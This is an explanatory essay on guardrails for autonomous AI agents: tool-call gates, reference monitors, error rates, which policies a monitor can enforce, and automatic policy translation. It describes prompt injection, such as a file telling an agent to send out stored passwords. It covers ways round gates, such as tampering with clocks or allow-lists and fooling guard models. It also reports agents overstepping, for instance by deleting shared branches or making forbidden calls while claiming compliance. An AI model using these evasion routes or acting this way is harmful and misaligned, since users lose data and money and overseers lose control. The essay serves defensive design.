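# Robust guardrails for autonomous AI systems: what the term requires and how it is put into practice

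## What guardrails are and why autonomous systems need different ones

In artificial intelligence, a guardrail is a control that keeps a system within limits that someone has set. People use the term broadly. *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer written for IBM (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), applies it to data cleaning, model training, application code, network security and corporate governance. Used that broadly, the term no longer refers to anything specific enough to test. Engineers, companies and politicians usually mean one of three narrower things by it.

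In the products most people know, a guardrail is a filter on the text going into and out of a model. A chatbot, for example, runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it, and a second program checks the user's messages and the model's replies. Krantz and Jonker describe one such filter, which checks a conversation sentence by sentence for hate speech, abuse and profanity, and either blocks what it finds or replaces it with a notice.

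In an autonomous system, a guardrail is a control that prevents or changes an action that would cross a set limit, or escalates it to a person.

Politicians use "guardrails" to mean rules for AI developers. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that the world urgently needed guardrails on AI, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four. Donald Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Rules for developers bind companies, so even strict ones could leave every AI agent in a country running with no control on its actions.

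### Agents, tool calls, policies and gates

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human review of each step. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. At the simple end, *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) counts any ordinary language model as an agent if it is given a list of tools and can either answer in prose or request to use one. At the complex end, groups of agents delegate work to each other for hours.

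That request is a tool call, a structured instruction to do something outside the model, such as send an email, run code or move money. The model only produces text. It writes the name of a tool and the details the tool needs, such as a recipient and an amount. The program around the model recognises the format and carries out the request. Other software can intervene after the model writes the request and before the program carries it out.

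A gate is a component that checks each tool call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or replaces it with something safer. It applies a policy, which is a set of rules that defines which actions are allowed, in which state and after which earlier events.

Such controls have become pressing because agents now run unsupervised for longer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted work stretches went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch was still about 45 seconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the deployment and autonomy of agents rose sharply during 2025, while methods of governing them are only beginning to emerge.

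### Why a filter on text does not stop a harmful action

Harmful text does its damage through a reader, so withholding it usually prevents the harm. Many actions, however, cannot be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's log of incidents, in which a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but the agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. A filter for abuse or personal data would not flag anything written in that exchange.

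Irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls sampled from its customers' software could not be undone, which is still about 8,000 actions. A typical example is an email to a customer. The estimate is uncertain because Claude classified the calls, the sample covers only one company's models, and the method considered each call separately.

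Checking each call on its own can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, gives the example of a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above a month's living costs. Each purchase is ordinary, and the command to proceed to checkout reads the same whether the account holds $5,000 or $50. The paper therefore defines failure by the state of the account rather than the wording of the agent's output. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which individually harmless tool calls combined into harmful sequences in over 90% of attempts. A gate that keeps no record of earlier calls would do no better against such sequences than a text filter.

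An agent also reads web pages, files and strangers' emails. These reach the model as text in the same stream as the user's instructions, so whoever wrote them can try to give the agent orders. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an agent reads, which it may then follow as if its user had given them. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a file contains an instruction to post the project's stored passwords to an outside address "for validation". A filter on requests would miss this because the user's request was innocent, and a filter on replies might too, because the agent's closing reply may be just as innocent. Anthropic screens incoming material and adds a warning when something looks like an attempted hijack, but any such screen will miss some attempts. The last chance to stop the theft is then when the agent tries to send the passwords.

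### An assistant that sends email and pays bills

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical paper on which policies a gate can uphold, works with an example small enough to keep in mind. An assistant acts for one user through tools that send email and transfer money, under three rules:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient never exceed a fixed cap in a day.
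- After the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further.

Software can check the cap exactly. Suppose it is $1,000, and the assistant has paid a plumber $300 in the morning and $400 at noon. At four o'clock it proposes another $400. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, adds the proposed amount to the $700 already spent, gets $1,100 and blocks the transfer. Nothing in the four o'clock payment distinguishes it from the one at noon; the difference lies entirely in the history. (A gate with the power to substitute could send $300 instead. Whether the user or the plumber wants a part payment is another matter.)

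The revocation rule is even easier because the gate has to store only one fact. Under both rules, the same history and proposal always produce the same answer, with no need for interpretation. This exactness depends on the inputs, so Ray specifies a trusted clock for the cap. Otherwise, an agent that could change the date could start a new day's allowance at any time.

The rule on personal data is different because a lookup can check only part of it, whether the address is on the approved list. Whether the email discloses personal data depends on what it means. A program can search for patterns such as phone numbers or account numbers, but it would miss "the woman in flat 4 who has just come back from dialysis", which identifies a person and discloses an illness. A person or another system has to judge the meaning, and either can make mistakes. The usual choice is a guard model, an AI model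 that scores another system's inputs, outputs or actions. The gate blocks the email when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

### Two kinds of error

A gate can let through an action that breaks a rule, or stop one that the rules permit. The miss rate is the share of rule-breaking actions that get through; the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that the gate wrongly stops. (Statisticians call these the false-negative and false-positive rates.) Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 break a rule:

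| | Gate allows | Gate blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action breaks a rule | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Action is permitted | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%, and the false-block rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. A single accuracy figure would hide both rates. This gate is right 97.6% of the time, but a gate that allowed everything would still be right 95% of the time, with a miss rate of 100%.

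The share of blocks that are mistakes also depends on how often actions break rules. If only 10 of the 1,000 actions broke a rule and the two rates stayed the same, the gate would stop 9 of those 10 and about 20 permitted actions, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. Users would then have a reason to switch the gate off.

For a given judge, missing fewer dangerous actions generally means blocking more harmless ones, and vice versa. Anthropic published both rates for Claude Code's two-stage automatic check. The first stage, which is quick and tuned to err toward blocking, missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks only what the first flagged, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, but misses on only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping,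 so the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

A person who approves an AI system's actions is also a guardrail, and can also miss dangerous ones. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers complete a coding session in which one approval request was replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers let through 86% of these commands, while the automatic check let through 11%. The testers were working on someone else's project and had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic has a product to promote. Even so, the gap is wide, and the testers got worse as the session went on.

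### Guardrails and training

Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests and, in Anthropic's case, to ask when a task is unclear. This training changes how often an agent proposes a bad action, and a gate then changes how often such a proposal takes effect.

Most refusal training has dealt with text, and it only partly carries over to actions. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields, including medicine and finance, and tried to persuade them to make forbidden calls. In one case, the model called the tools that look up and export protected records, then replied that it had to follow data protection protocols. All six models produced such contradictions, which a filter reading only the replies would have missed. Even when the standing instructions required the model to verify authorisation before any call, 219 contradictions remained.

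Gupta and colleagues measured the gap more cleanly. They gave five open models the same harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available, and kept only the requests that the model had refused in chat. With tools, between 10% and 52% of these led to an unsafe call, depending on the model. The model with the lowest figure seldom used its tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. Some of the gap may come from phrasing, since the tool versions of the requests named the tools, and the models are smaller and older than today's leading models. But the finding agrees with that of Cartagena and Teixeira, who tested stronger models.

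A gate does not correct the model's behavior either. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on a gate that blocked forbidden calls, less private information leaked, but the models attempted such calls as often as before. Adding training to a gate can reduce the number of bad actions that get through. If an agent proposes 50 bad actions in 1,000 and the gate misses 10%, five take effect; if training cuts the proposals to 5, the expected number falls to 0.5. This assumes that the gate catches the same share of the remaining bad actions, which is doubtful. A well-trained agent's errors tend to look like reasonable problem-solving, and Anthropic's check missed 17% of such errors, compared with 5.7% of artificial attempts to smuggle data out.

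A prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, shows that guardrails add more protection for some models than for others. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent ran with full access and 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Against the newest Claude models, Anthropic reports, about one attack in a thousand succeeded without a check and none with it. Because so few of these attacks succeeded even without a check, the test provides little evidence of how good the guardrail is for those models.

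According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, and that agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. Some limits also cannot come from training, because they are specific to one user, who may change them at any time. A cap of $1,000 a day or a list of eleven approved correspondents, for example, has to be stored outside the model, where the user can edit it and a program can look it up.

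## What a guardrail must do to count as robust

A guardrail is robust if it keeps working when someone attacks it, when part of it breaks, when the agent meets a task its developers never tried, and after the agent has taken thousands of actions. This definition is too vague to test, so the table splits it into requirements and gives, for each, a finding that would show that a guardrail does not meet it.

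| Requirement | A guardrail fails it if |
|---|---|
| Stated policy | nobody can tell from the written rules whether a given action was allowed |
| Full coverage | the agent can cause a consequential effect by a route that has no check |
| Protection from tampering | the agent can change the check, its rules or the facts it relies on |
| Failing closed | an action goes ahead when the check crashes, times out or lacks evidence |
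| Resistance to adaptive attackers | its miss rate passes the limit once an attacker knows how it works |
| Unfamiliar conditions | its miss rate passes the limit on tasks or tools absent from its tests |
| Long episodes | the chance of at least one breach in a whole episode passes the limit |
| More capable agents | its miss rate passes the limit when a stronger model replaces the old one |
| Stated cost | its developer cannot say how much legitimate work it blocks or delays |

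The developer has to set these limits in advance, because without them any test result could count as a pass.

### The reference monitor

The requirements on coverage and tampering are more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to do so safely. Computer security had until then mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the panel's conclusions, focused on a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run programs on the machine. A hijacked agent is in much the same position, since it already holds its user's passwords and permissions.

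Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what it may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". That table is the stated policy. The mechanism that applies it has to meet three conditions:

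- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs every time.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Size matters because people who cannot examine the whole mechanism cannot know that it always runs and always decides correctly.

Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off, so the check did not always run. The operating system could not serve as the check either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to test completely. The system was also open to tampering, since several test teams had already broken in. Anderson also warned that when such a team fails, this shows only that the team found no way in, not that the system is secure.

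The three conditions still appear almost word for word in the catalogue of security controls kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the catalogue entry, shows that the institute leaves the reference monitor out of all its baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for systems of low, moderate and high importance. An organisation can therefore adopt even the strictest baseline without building a reference monitor.

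### Applying the conditions to agents

A gate on tool calls can act as an agent's reference monitor. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the process as a cycle. The monitor records the current state, *s*. When the agent proposes a tool call, *t*, the monitor pauses it and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ describes how each call changes the state. If the policy forbids *s′*, the monitor blocks the call and keeps *s*. Otherwise the call runs and *s′* becomes the current state. In the plumber example, *s* is the $700 already paid, *t* is the further $400, and *s′* is $1,100, which is over the cap.

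Coverage depends on where the gate sits, because its position determines which operations it can observe and which effects it can prevent, according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). A gate on tool calls receives "run this program" as one request, although the program may go on to open hundreds of files. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a lower-level gate on system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system. This gate checks each call before it takes effect, so it can stop a single harmful step and let the rest of the program run. However, the purpose of an action is harder to identify at this level. For example, an encrypted message to a bank looks much the same whether it moves $4 or $4,000.

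Developers can easily overestimate their own coverage. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) built a gate into the core of an experimental operating system and at first claimed that it checked all 123 paths from agent to system. A recount for a later version listed 59 paths, six of which reached protected resources unchecked. The count covers only Son's own system, and nobody else appears to have repeated it. Still, a list of paths that shows whether each one is checked is the right kind of evidence, because a critic can look for missing paths.

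The coding agents in wide use are further from meeting the conditions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares current agents with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and reports a full equivalent for 11 and none for 65. The totals are only a rough guide, since the list includes debuggers and crash reports, but most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as an activity log that the agent cannot rewrite. Experiments on three products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google showed that access checks sat in individual tools and did not cover every path to the same resource. They also showed that a model reviewing the agent's permissions read text that the agent controlled, which is a weakness under the tampering condition.

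Many developers write their rules into the prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before it starts work. Li and Huang's team argues that such rules meet none of Anderson's conditions, because the model may fail to apply a rule, other text may lead it to do something else, and nobody can test a large model completely. The researchers trace the problem to agent designers' assumption that the model is a cooperative part of the system, whereas designers of operating systems expect that a program may be hostile.

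### Failing closed, and what it costs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) added the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system should forbid any access that nobody has allowed. Failing closed extends this principle to breakdowns. For example, Son's gate refuses every tool call when the judging model is unavailable. Ray applies the same idea to gaps in the rules by treating any case the rule-writer forgot as a violation.

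The drawback is that when the check goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. Refusing is also not always safe, since a drone in mid-air needs some default other than doing nothing.

A gate that blocked everything would pass most of the tests in the table and be useless, so the requirements must also account for the legitimate work a gate blocks or delays. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a gate which can only release or refuse an action has to decide on the spot, often without knowing where the data came from or what the user intended, so it must lean towards either refusing legitimate work or releasing attacks. *Kairos* proposes holding some effects back and deciding later, which replaces some false blocks with delays. With either design, the miss rate and the false-block rate mean little unless the developer reports both at the same setting, as Ray recommends.

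### What the guardrail metaphor hides

Anderson wanted a mechanism that people could examine from end to end. The limits that training puts into an AI model can't be examined that way, although the word "guardrail" suggests they can. Nobody can see exactly where such a limit lies or calculate what it will withstand, whereas an inspector can see where a rail stands on a mountain road and an engineer can find out how heavy a vehicle it will hold. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which introduces a paper on AI guardrails, asks whether the idea of a guardrail is too simple and turns to safety engineering for something more specific.

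Safety engineers often use a hierarchy of controls to decide what to try first. The best-known workplace version has five levels, in this order: removing the hazard, replacing it with something less dangerous, adding physical safeguards such as a blade cover, giving instructions and training, and providing protective clothing. By the same logic, an assistant that never needs to move money is safer without a payment tool than with one and a careful judge.

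Some limits are much easier to set than others. A fixed-wing drone stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle, so engineers can calculate the limit and build a control that measures the angle in flight and overrides any command that would exceed it. Setting a limit is harder for an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The right dose of a drug to raise blood pressure depends on the patient's condition and on earlier doses, so no single number separates safe doses from dangerous ones.

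The ranking of kinds of control is only a rough guide, since a well-built control of a lower-ranked kind can outperform a badly built one of a higher-ranked kind. A high rank is a reason to try a control early, but its developer still has to test it.

### Attackers, unfamiliar conditions and stronger agents

A miss rate measured on ordinary cases is an average, but an adaptive attacker looks for the cases that the guardrail misses. Ray calculates the effect on a gate set so that the chance of a breach in an episode of *H* actions is at most δ. If an attacker alters the text that the gate's judge reads, and can raise the miss rate on each action by up to η, the guarantee weakens from δ to δ + *H*η. In an episode of 1,000 actions, an η of only 0.1 percentage points makes *H*η equal to 1. A breach is not certain in that case, but the earlier calibration gives no assurance against one.

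Even a perfect reference monitor would not stop every attack. Anderson's design assumes that the system can always identify the user it is acting for. Prompt injection undermines that assumption, because the agent may carry out a stranger's orders with its user's permissions. If a hidden instruction led the agent to forward a confidential letter to someone on the user's list of approved recipients, the monitor would allow the email.

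Unfamiliar conditions weaken the evidence that a guardrail works, even when no one is attacking it. Ray's guarantee holds only if the rule-breaking actions that arise in use resemble those in the calibration set, so calibrating a judge on English emails does not guarantee its performance on Welsh ones. Fixed rules are less affected, since $700 plus $400 exceeds a $1,000 limit whatever language the emails are in. But a new tool that buys gift cards might move money without adding to the total that the rule checks.

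A guardrail's miss rate can also become outdated when the agent gets stronger. A stronger agent may find routes that a weaker one never tried, or give more convincing reasons for a bad action. The miss rate therefore applies only to the agent it was measured with, and a developer who changes the model has to measure it again. The conditions on coverage and tampering should depend less on the agent's ability. If the assistant has no payment tool and no other route to the bank, a more intelligent model could make a payment only by finding a flaw in the barrier itself.

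### How small miss rates add up

Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposed actions break a rule and that its guardrail misses 5% of those. Each action then has a 0.05% chance of being a breach. Over 1,000 independent actions, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 39%.

In general, if a share *q* of actions break a rule and the miss rate is β, Ray gives the chance over *H* actions as 1 − (1 − *q*β)^*H*. With *q* at 1%, it grows as follows:

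| Miss rate | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the chance of a breach in 1,000 actions to 1%, the guardrail needs a miss rate of about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of its original rate. Confirming a rate that low takes thousands of rule-breaking test cases. The alternative is to reduce *q* or *H*, by giving the agent fewer chances to break a rule or by ending episodes sooner.

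The formula assumes that each action is independent of the others, but in practice misses tend to come in bunches. A judge that cannot process one language, for example, might miss every violation in the 5% of episodes that use it and catch every violation elsewhere. Its miss rate would still be 5%, but only about 5% of episodes would contain a breach, with about ten breaches in each. Such bunching cannot raise the chance of a breach above the expected number of breaches, *H* × *q* × β, which is 0.5 in the opening example. The target miss rate of 0.1% therefore holds without the independence assumption.

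It does not hold if *q* and β change, and blocking an action can change them. A blocked agent may try another way. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five does is 23%. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without a particular gate. In 29 of them an attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 22 only with it. Ray concludes that blocking altered what the agent did next, so a developer cannot predict a gate's performance just by scoring recordings of an agent that ran without one.

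### Layers that fail together

Developers often add a second guardrail to catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of rule-breaking actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of those actions (10% × 10%) get past both. If they fail on the same cases, 10% still get past both, and the second guardrail adds nothing. When two or more safeguards fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure.

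Adding a second layer can also increase false blocks. If either layer can block an action and each wrongly blocks 2% of permitted actions, together they wrongly block between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their false blocks overlap. In the worst case, the layers miss the same harmful actions but wrongly block different permitted ones, so the user gets twice as many false blocks as with one layer and no extra safety.

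If two layers each miss 10% of the actions they should catch, a developer cannot tell from those rates alone where the pair's miss rate falls between 1% and 10%. The developer has to test the second layer on the actions the first one missed. If the second layer misses 40% of those, the pair misses 10% × 40% = 4%.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Two guard models built on the same underlying model may have the same blind spots, and a misleading passage in an email can deceive both if both read it. Two different programs that enforce the daily cap will both fail if they take the date from a clock that the agent can change. Layers that rely on different evidence have fewer ways to fail together. A fixed cap on payments doesn't depend on what an email says, so it still applies when an email fools a guard model into approving a $5,000 transfer.

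## Writing rules that can be enforced

A gate can enforce a rule only if someone has turned it into a test that a program can run on a proposed action. For example, a policy might forbid an agent that reads and updates patients' medical records from making any change until the user has explicitly confirmed the exact content of that change. A nurse would understand this policy immediately, but a programmer has to decide which actions count as changes, what counts as a confirmation, and how the gate will detect whether the user has given one.

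In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated a policy of this kind into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. Their confirmation rule lists four tools that write to the record and blocks any call to them unless a stored flag is true. A separate program sets the flag once the assistant has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in the latest message.

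### The choices behind a rule

A rule is only as reliable as the source of its facts. The gate can read the tool's name directly from the call, but the confirmation flag comes from software that interprets a conversation. Another rule in the set blocks prescriptions until the user has confirmed an allergy check, which the software detects by matching words such as "allergy", "verified" or "none" in the user's earlier messages. A user who typed "none" in reply to a different question might unlock the prescription. For a payment cap, the bank's ledger is a better source than the agent's own report of its spending, provided the agent can't edit the ledger.

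Whoever writes a rule also has to choose how much history to keep. Cedar is stateless, meaning that it decides each request using only the information supplied with it and keeps no record afterwards. Mondl and colleagues therefore used a separate program to condense earlier events into flags, such as whether a proposed entry repeats one the agent has already made. This works, but Cedar's formal guarantees then cover only the last step, in which the engine checks whether the flag is true or false. They don't cover the code that computes the flag, which can have bugs like any other software.

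Some facts will be missing when the gate checks for them. The confirmation rule blocks the write if the flag is absent. Another rule, which makes the assistant restate the patient's identity before a write, applies only if the flag is present and false, so it does nothing when the flag is missing. The default permits any action that no other rule forbids. It would therefore allow a new tool that nobody has written a rule for, even though the engine blocks everything if it crashes. Ray's opposite default would block the tool, even if it were harmless, until someone wrote a rule for it.

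Someone also has to be able to change the rules, but the agent should not. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) treats a change of permissions as one more action for the monitor to check. In its example, only someone with a "control" right over a file can grant or remove other people's rights to it. To protect the email assistant's rules from tampering, the user edits the list of approved recipients on a screen the agent cannot operate. If the gate took its list from the user's contacts and the agent had a tool for adding contacts, the agent could approve its own recipients.

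### What a gate can enforce at all

No gate can enforce certain policies, however well they are written. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor has information about the program's past steps and its next one, but not about any after that. He proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens by some finite point in the run and nothing the program does afterward can undo it.

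Let *P* be the set of infinite sequences of actions that comply with the policy, where a program that stops counts as doing nothing forever. *P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* begins with a finite part that no continuation can bring into *P*. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory, which it sets at the first file read. If the program later tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. The daily cap and the revocation rule are also safety properties, because a breach is complete as soon as the payment or message goes out.

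"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. Suppose the assistant pays the plumber at four o'clock and no confirmation has arrived by midnight. The assistant hasn't yet broken the rule, because a confirmation could still come later, and that remains true every day afterward. If the confirmation never comes, the assistant has broken the rule, but no one could have identified the breach on any particular day.

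Ray uses this example to show a limit of gates on irreversible actions. The gate has to allow or block the payment when the assistant proposes it at four o'clock, and at that point an assistant that will confirm a minute later looks identical to one that won't. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the money is gone and the gate has failed, but blocking the payment also stops the assistant that would have confirmed.

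The general proof works the same way. Ray requires a gate to be sound, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the policy, and transparent, meaning that it never alters a proposed sequence that complies. If a policy is not a safety property, there is a forbidden sequence whose every initial part could still be continued in a way that complies. A transparent gate has to allow each action in that sequence, because the agent might still be following a compliant one. It therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, so it is not sound. The same limit applies even if the gate can substitute another action or decide partly at random.

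Conversely, a gate can enforce any safety property if it can recognise the opening sequences of actions that violate it. The gate blocks only the action that would complete such a sequence. This assumes that every fact the rule relies on is correct, which no method of judging whether data is personal can guarantee.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analysed monitors that can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, as well as halt the program. Such a monitor could hold the payment back and release it when the confirmation arrives. But the paper proved that these extra powers add nothing if the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before it considers the next, and the program may do anything in any order. Under those conditions, only safety properties can be enforced. A monitor usually has to pass actions on in this way when the program waits for a reply before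 it continues. For example, if the confirmation is the plumber's receipt, it will never arrive while the monitor is holding the payment.

A gate cannot enforce a deadline such as "Every payment is confirmed within ten minutes." The rule is a safety property, because a breach shows when the ten minutes are up, but the only way to prevent the breach would be to stop the clock. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Such a rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds, because a monitor can stop a program from taking steps.

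Other changes work better for the payment. The rule can require a confirmation before the payment, which makes it a rule about the order of events. It can forbid the assistant to do anything after a payment except confirm it, although the assistant could then stop without confirming. Or the software can send the confirmation itself. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this last option with a San Francisco cable car, whose passengers may show a ticket before or after boarding. A monitor that shows the ticket for the passenger at boarding enforces the rule, because showing it twice does no harm. The same approach would work for a confirmation that the payment software can write, but not for one that must come from the plumber.

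Rules about what an observer can infer are hard to enforce for a different reason. Whether a reply leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have replied if the secret had been different, but a monitor can observe only the actual run. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks really enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending anything after reading the secret file. A stricter rule stops every action the original would have stopped, but it may also stop many that the original would have allowed, and at the extreme it blocks everything.

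### Whether a rule can ever fire

Before switching on a rule set, its author would like to know that each rule can fire on some sequence of actions. A rule that can never fire usually contains a mistake. For example, it might wait for a counter to reach 10 when another rule always resets the counter at 9. Ray proves that detecting such rules is undecidable in a sufficiently rich language, which means that any program for detecting them must give a wrong answer or run forever on some rule sets.

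Two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero are enough, with a finite list of instructions, to carry out any computation. The proof turns any program of this kind into a policy in which each action by the agent advances the program one step and a violation occurs when the program halts. The policy can be violated if and only if the program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs halt, so no general method can tell which of these policies can be violated. Enforcing one of them is still easy, because the gate only has to work out the program's next step.

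Ray also describes a restricted language in which the question always has an answer. Counters can only go up, and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. Each recipient has separate counters, so the plumber's total doesn't affect the electrician's. The language can still express a cap per recipient, a ban on sending after revocation, an overall quota, or a requirement to log in before opening a file. A daily limit needs no reset, because each day starts a new counter for each recipient.

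These restrictions reduce an infinite number of situations to a finite one. With a cap of $1,000 and payments in whole dollars, the checker doesn't need to distinguish a total of $1,001 from one of $50,000, since both are over the cap and neither can come down. That leaves 1,002 possible values, one for each total from $0 to $1,000 and one for anything higher. The number of recipients doesn't matter either, because if any recipient's total can break the cap, it can do so with no other recipient involved. The checker can therefore search every case for one representative recipient. The search may take a long time, but the memory it needs grows only moderately with the size of the rule set (the problem is in PSPACE).

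The tradeoff is that the language cannot express some natural rules. "A refund restores the allowance" requires a counter that goes down, and "never spend more on travel than on equipment" requires comparing two counters. A gate can still enforce such rules, but an automatic check of the rule set is then no longer guaranteed to finish. Ray's result is in a recent preprint, with a proof written for human readers. The accompanying program tests the method on small cases, with caps up to three and sequences of up to five actions, and Ray does not present it as a machine-checked proof.

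### Translating a written policy automatically

Writing rules by hand is slow. MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with medical records, came with no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues created one with 88 rules, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the first draft. According to Mondl and colleagues at the security company Sondera, Hong's team then hand-wrote guardrails for only 23 of them. Mondl's team fed all 88 rules to an automatic translator.

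The translator starts with a program that reads the definitions of the agent's tools and lists the valid tool names, fields and data types. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then writes candidate Cedar rules from that list, the agent's instructions and the policy. A "hard critic", made of Cedar's own checking tools, checks for syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that can have no effect. A "soft critic", two passes by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, assesses whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. Gemini 3 Pro then tries again, using the feedback from both critics. Only the hard critic's results are certain, and they concern the form of the rules, while the check on their meaning depends on a language model's judgment.

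The team replayed recorded agent runs against the finished rules. "Raw" agents sent unstructured web requests, while "typed" agents used a separate tool for each kind of request. The adversarial tasks were designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy.

| Recorded runs | Broke one of the 23 hand-written rules | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked by Cedar, of runs that tried to write |
|---|---|---|---|
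| Ordinary tasks, raw | 39% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Ordinary tasks, typed | 23% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary tasks, typed, with hand-written guardrails | 0% | 55.7% | 98.8% |
| Adversarial tasks, raw | 78% | 72.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial tasks, typed | 62% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Adversarial tasks, typed, with hand-written guardrails | 0% | 85.7% | 100% |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the higher Cedar figures to wider coverage of the policy, although the Cedar figure is lower in the two rows for raw agents. In the rows with hand-written guardrails, the Cedar rules stop many runs that the 23 rules let through, but the results don't show whether those runs should have been stopped. A gate that refused every write would have scored 100% throughout the last column, on both ordinary and adversarial tasks. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require confirmation before any write, and an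 agent in a recording cannot respond to a block by asking for confirmation. The experiment measured coverage and not how much useful work the agent could still do, so the false-block rate is unknown.

The paper does not report how many of the 88 rules the translation covers, and the number is hard to determine. The Cedar rules in its appendix cite 17 numbered provisions, some with several requirements, and a comment in the code describes the policy as 56 bullet points. About a third of the firings came from rules that are not in the policy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had transcribed those rules from the software Hong's team built, to make the comparison fair.

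The translation's omissions are clearer. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules, because they concern how the agent presents itself, reasons about a case, describes its work or refuses misuse. The translation also lacks rules against pasting whole records into a reply, filling in details the user never gave, and claiming without verification that a task is complete. All of these requirements depend on the meaning of text. Cedar can refuse a tool call, but it cannot stop an agent from falsely telling a doctor that it has ordered a test.

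### When the enforced rule is the wrong one

A gate applies a rule as written, even if it is not what anyone wanted. The policy behind the Cedar rules allows an order to have urgent priority only if the user asked for it. But one of the transcribed rules, which fired 280 times, requires any medical service order with a priority to be marked "stat", meaning immediately. An ordinary order marked "routine" fails this rule. If the agent changes it to "stat", it fails the urgency requirement, so it can pass only if the agent leaves the priority blank. A check for contradictions may not catch this problem, because some orders still pass.

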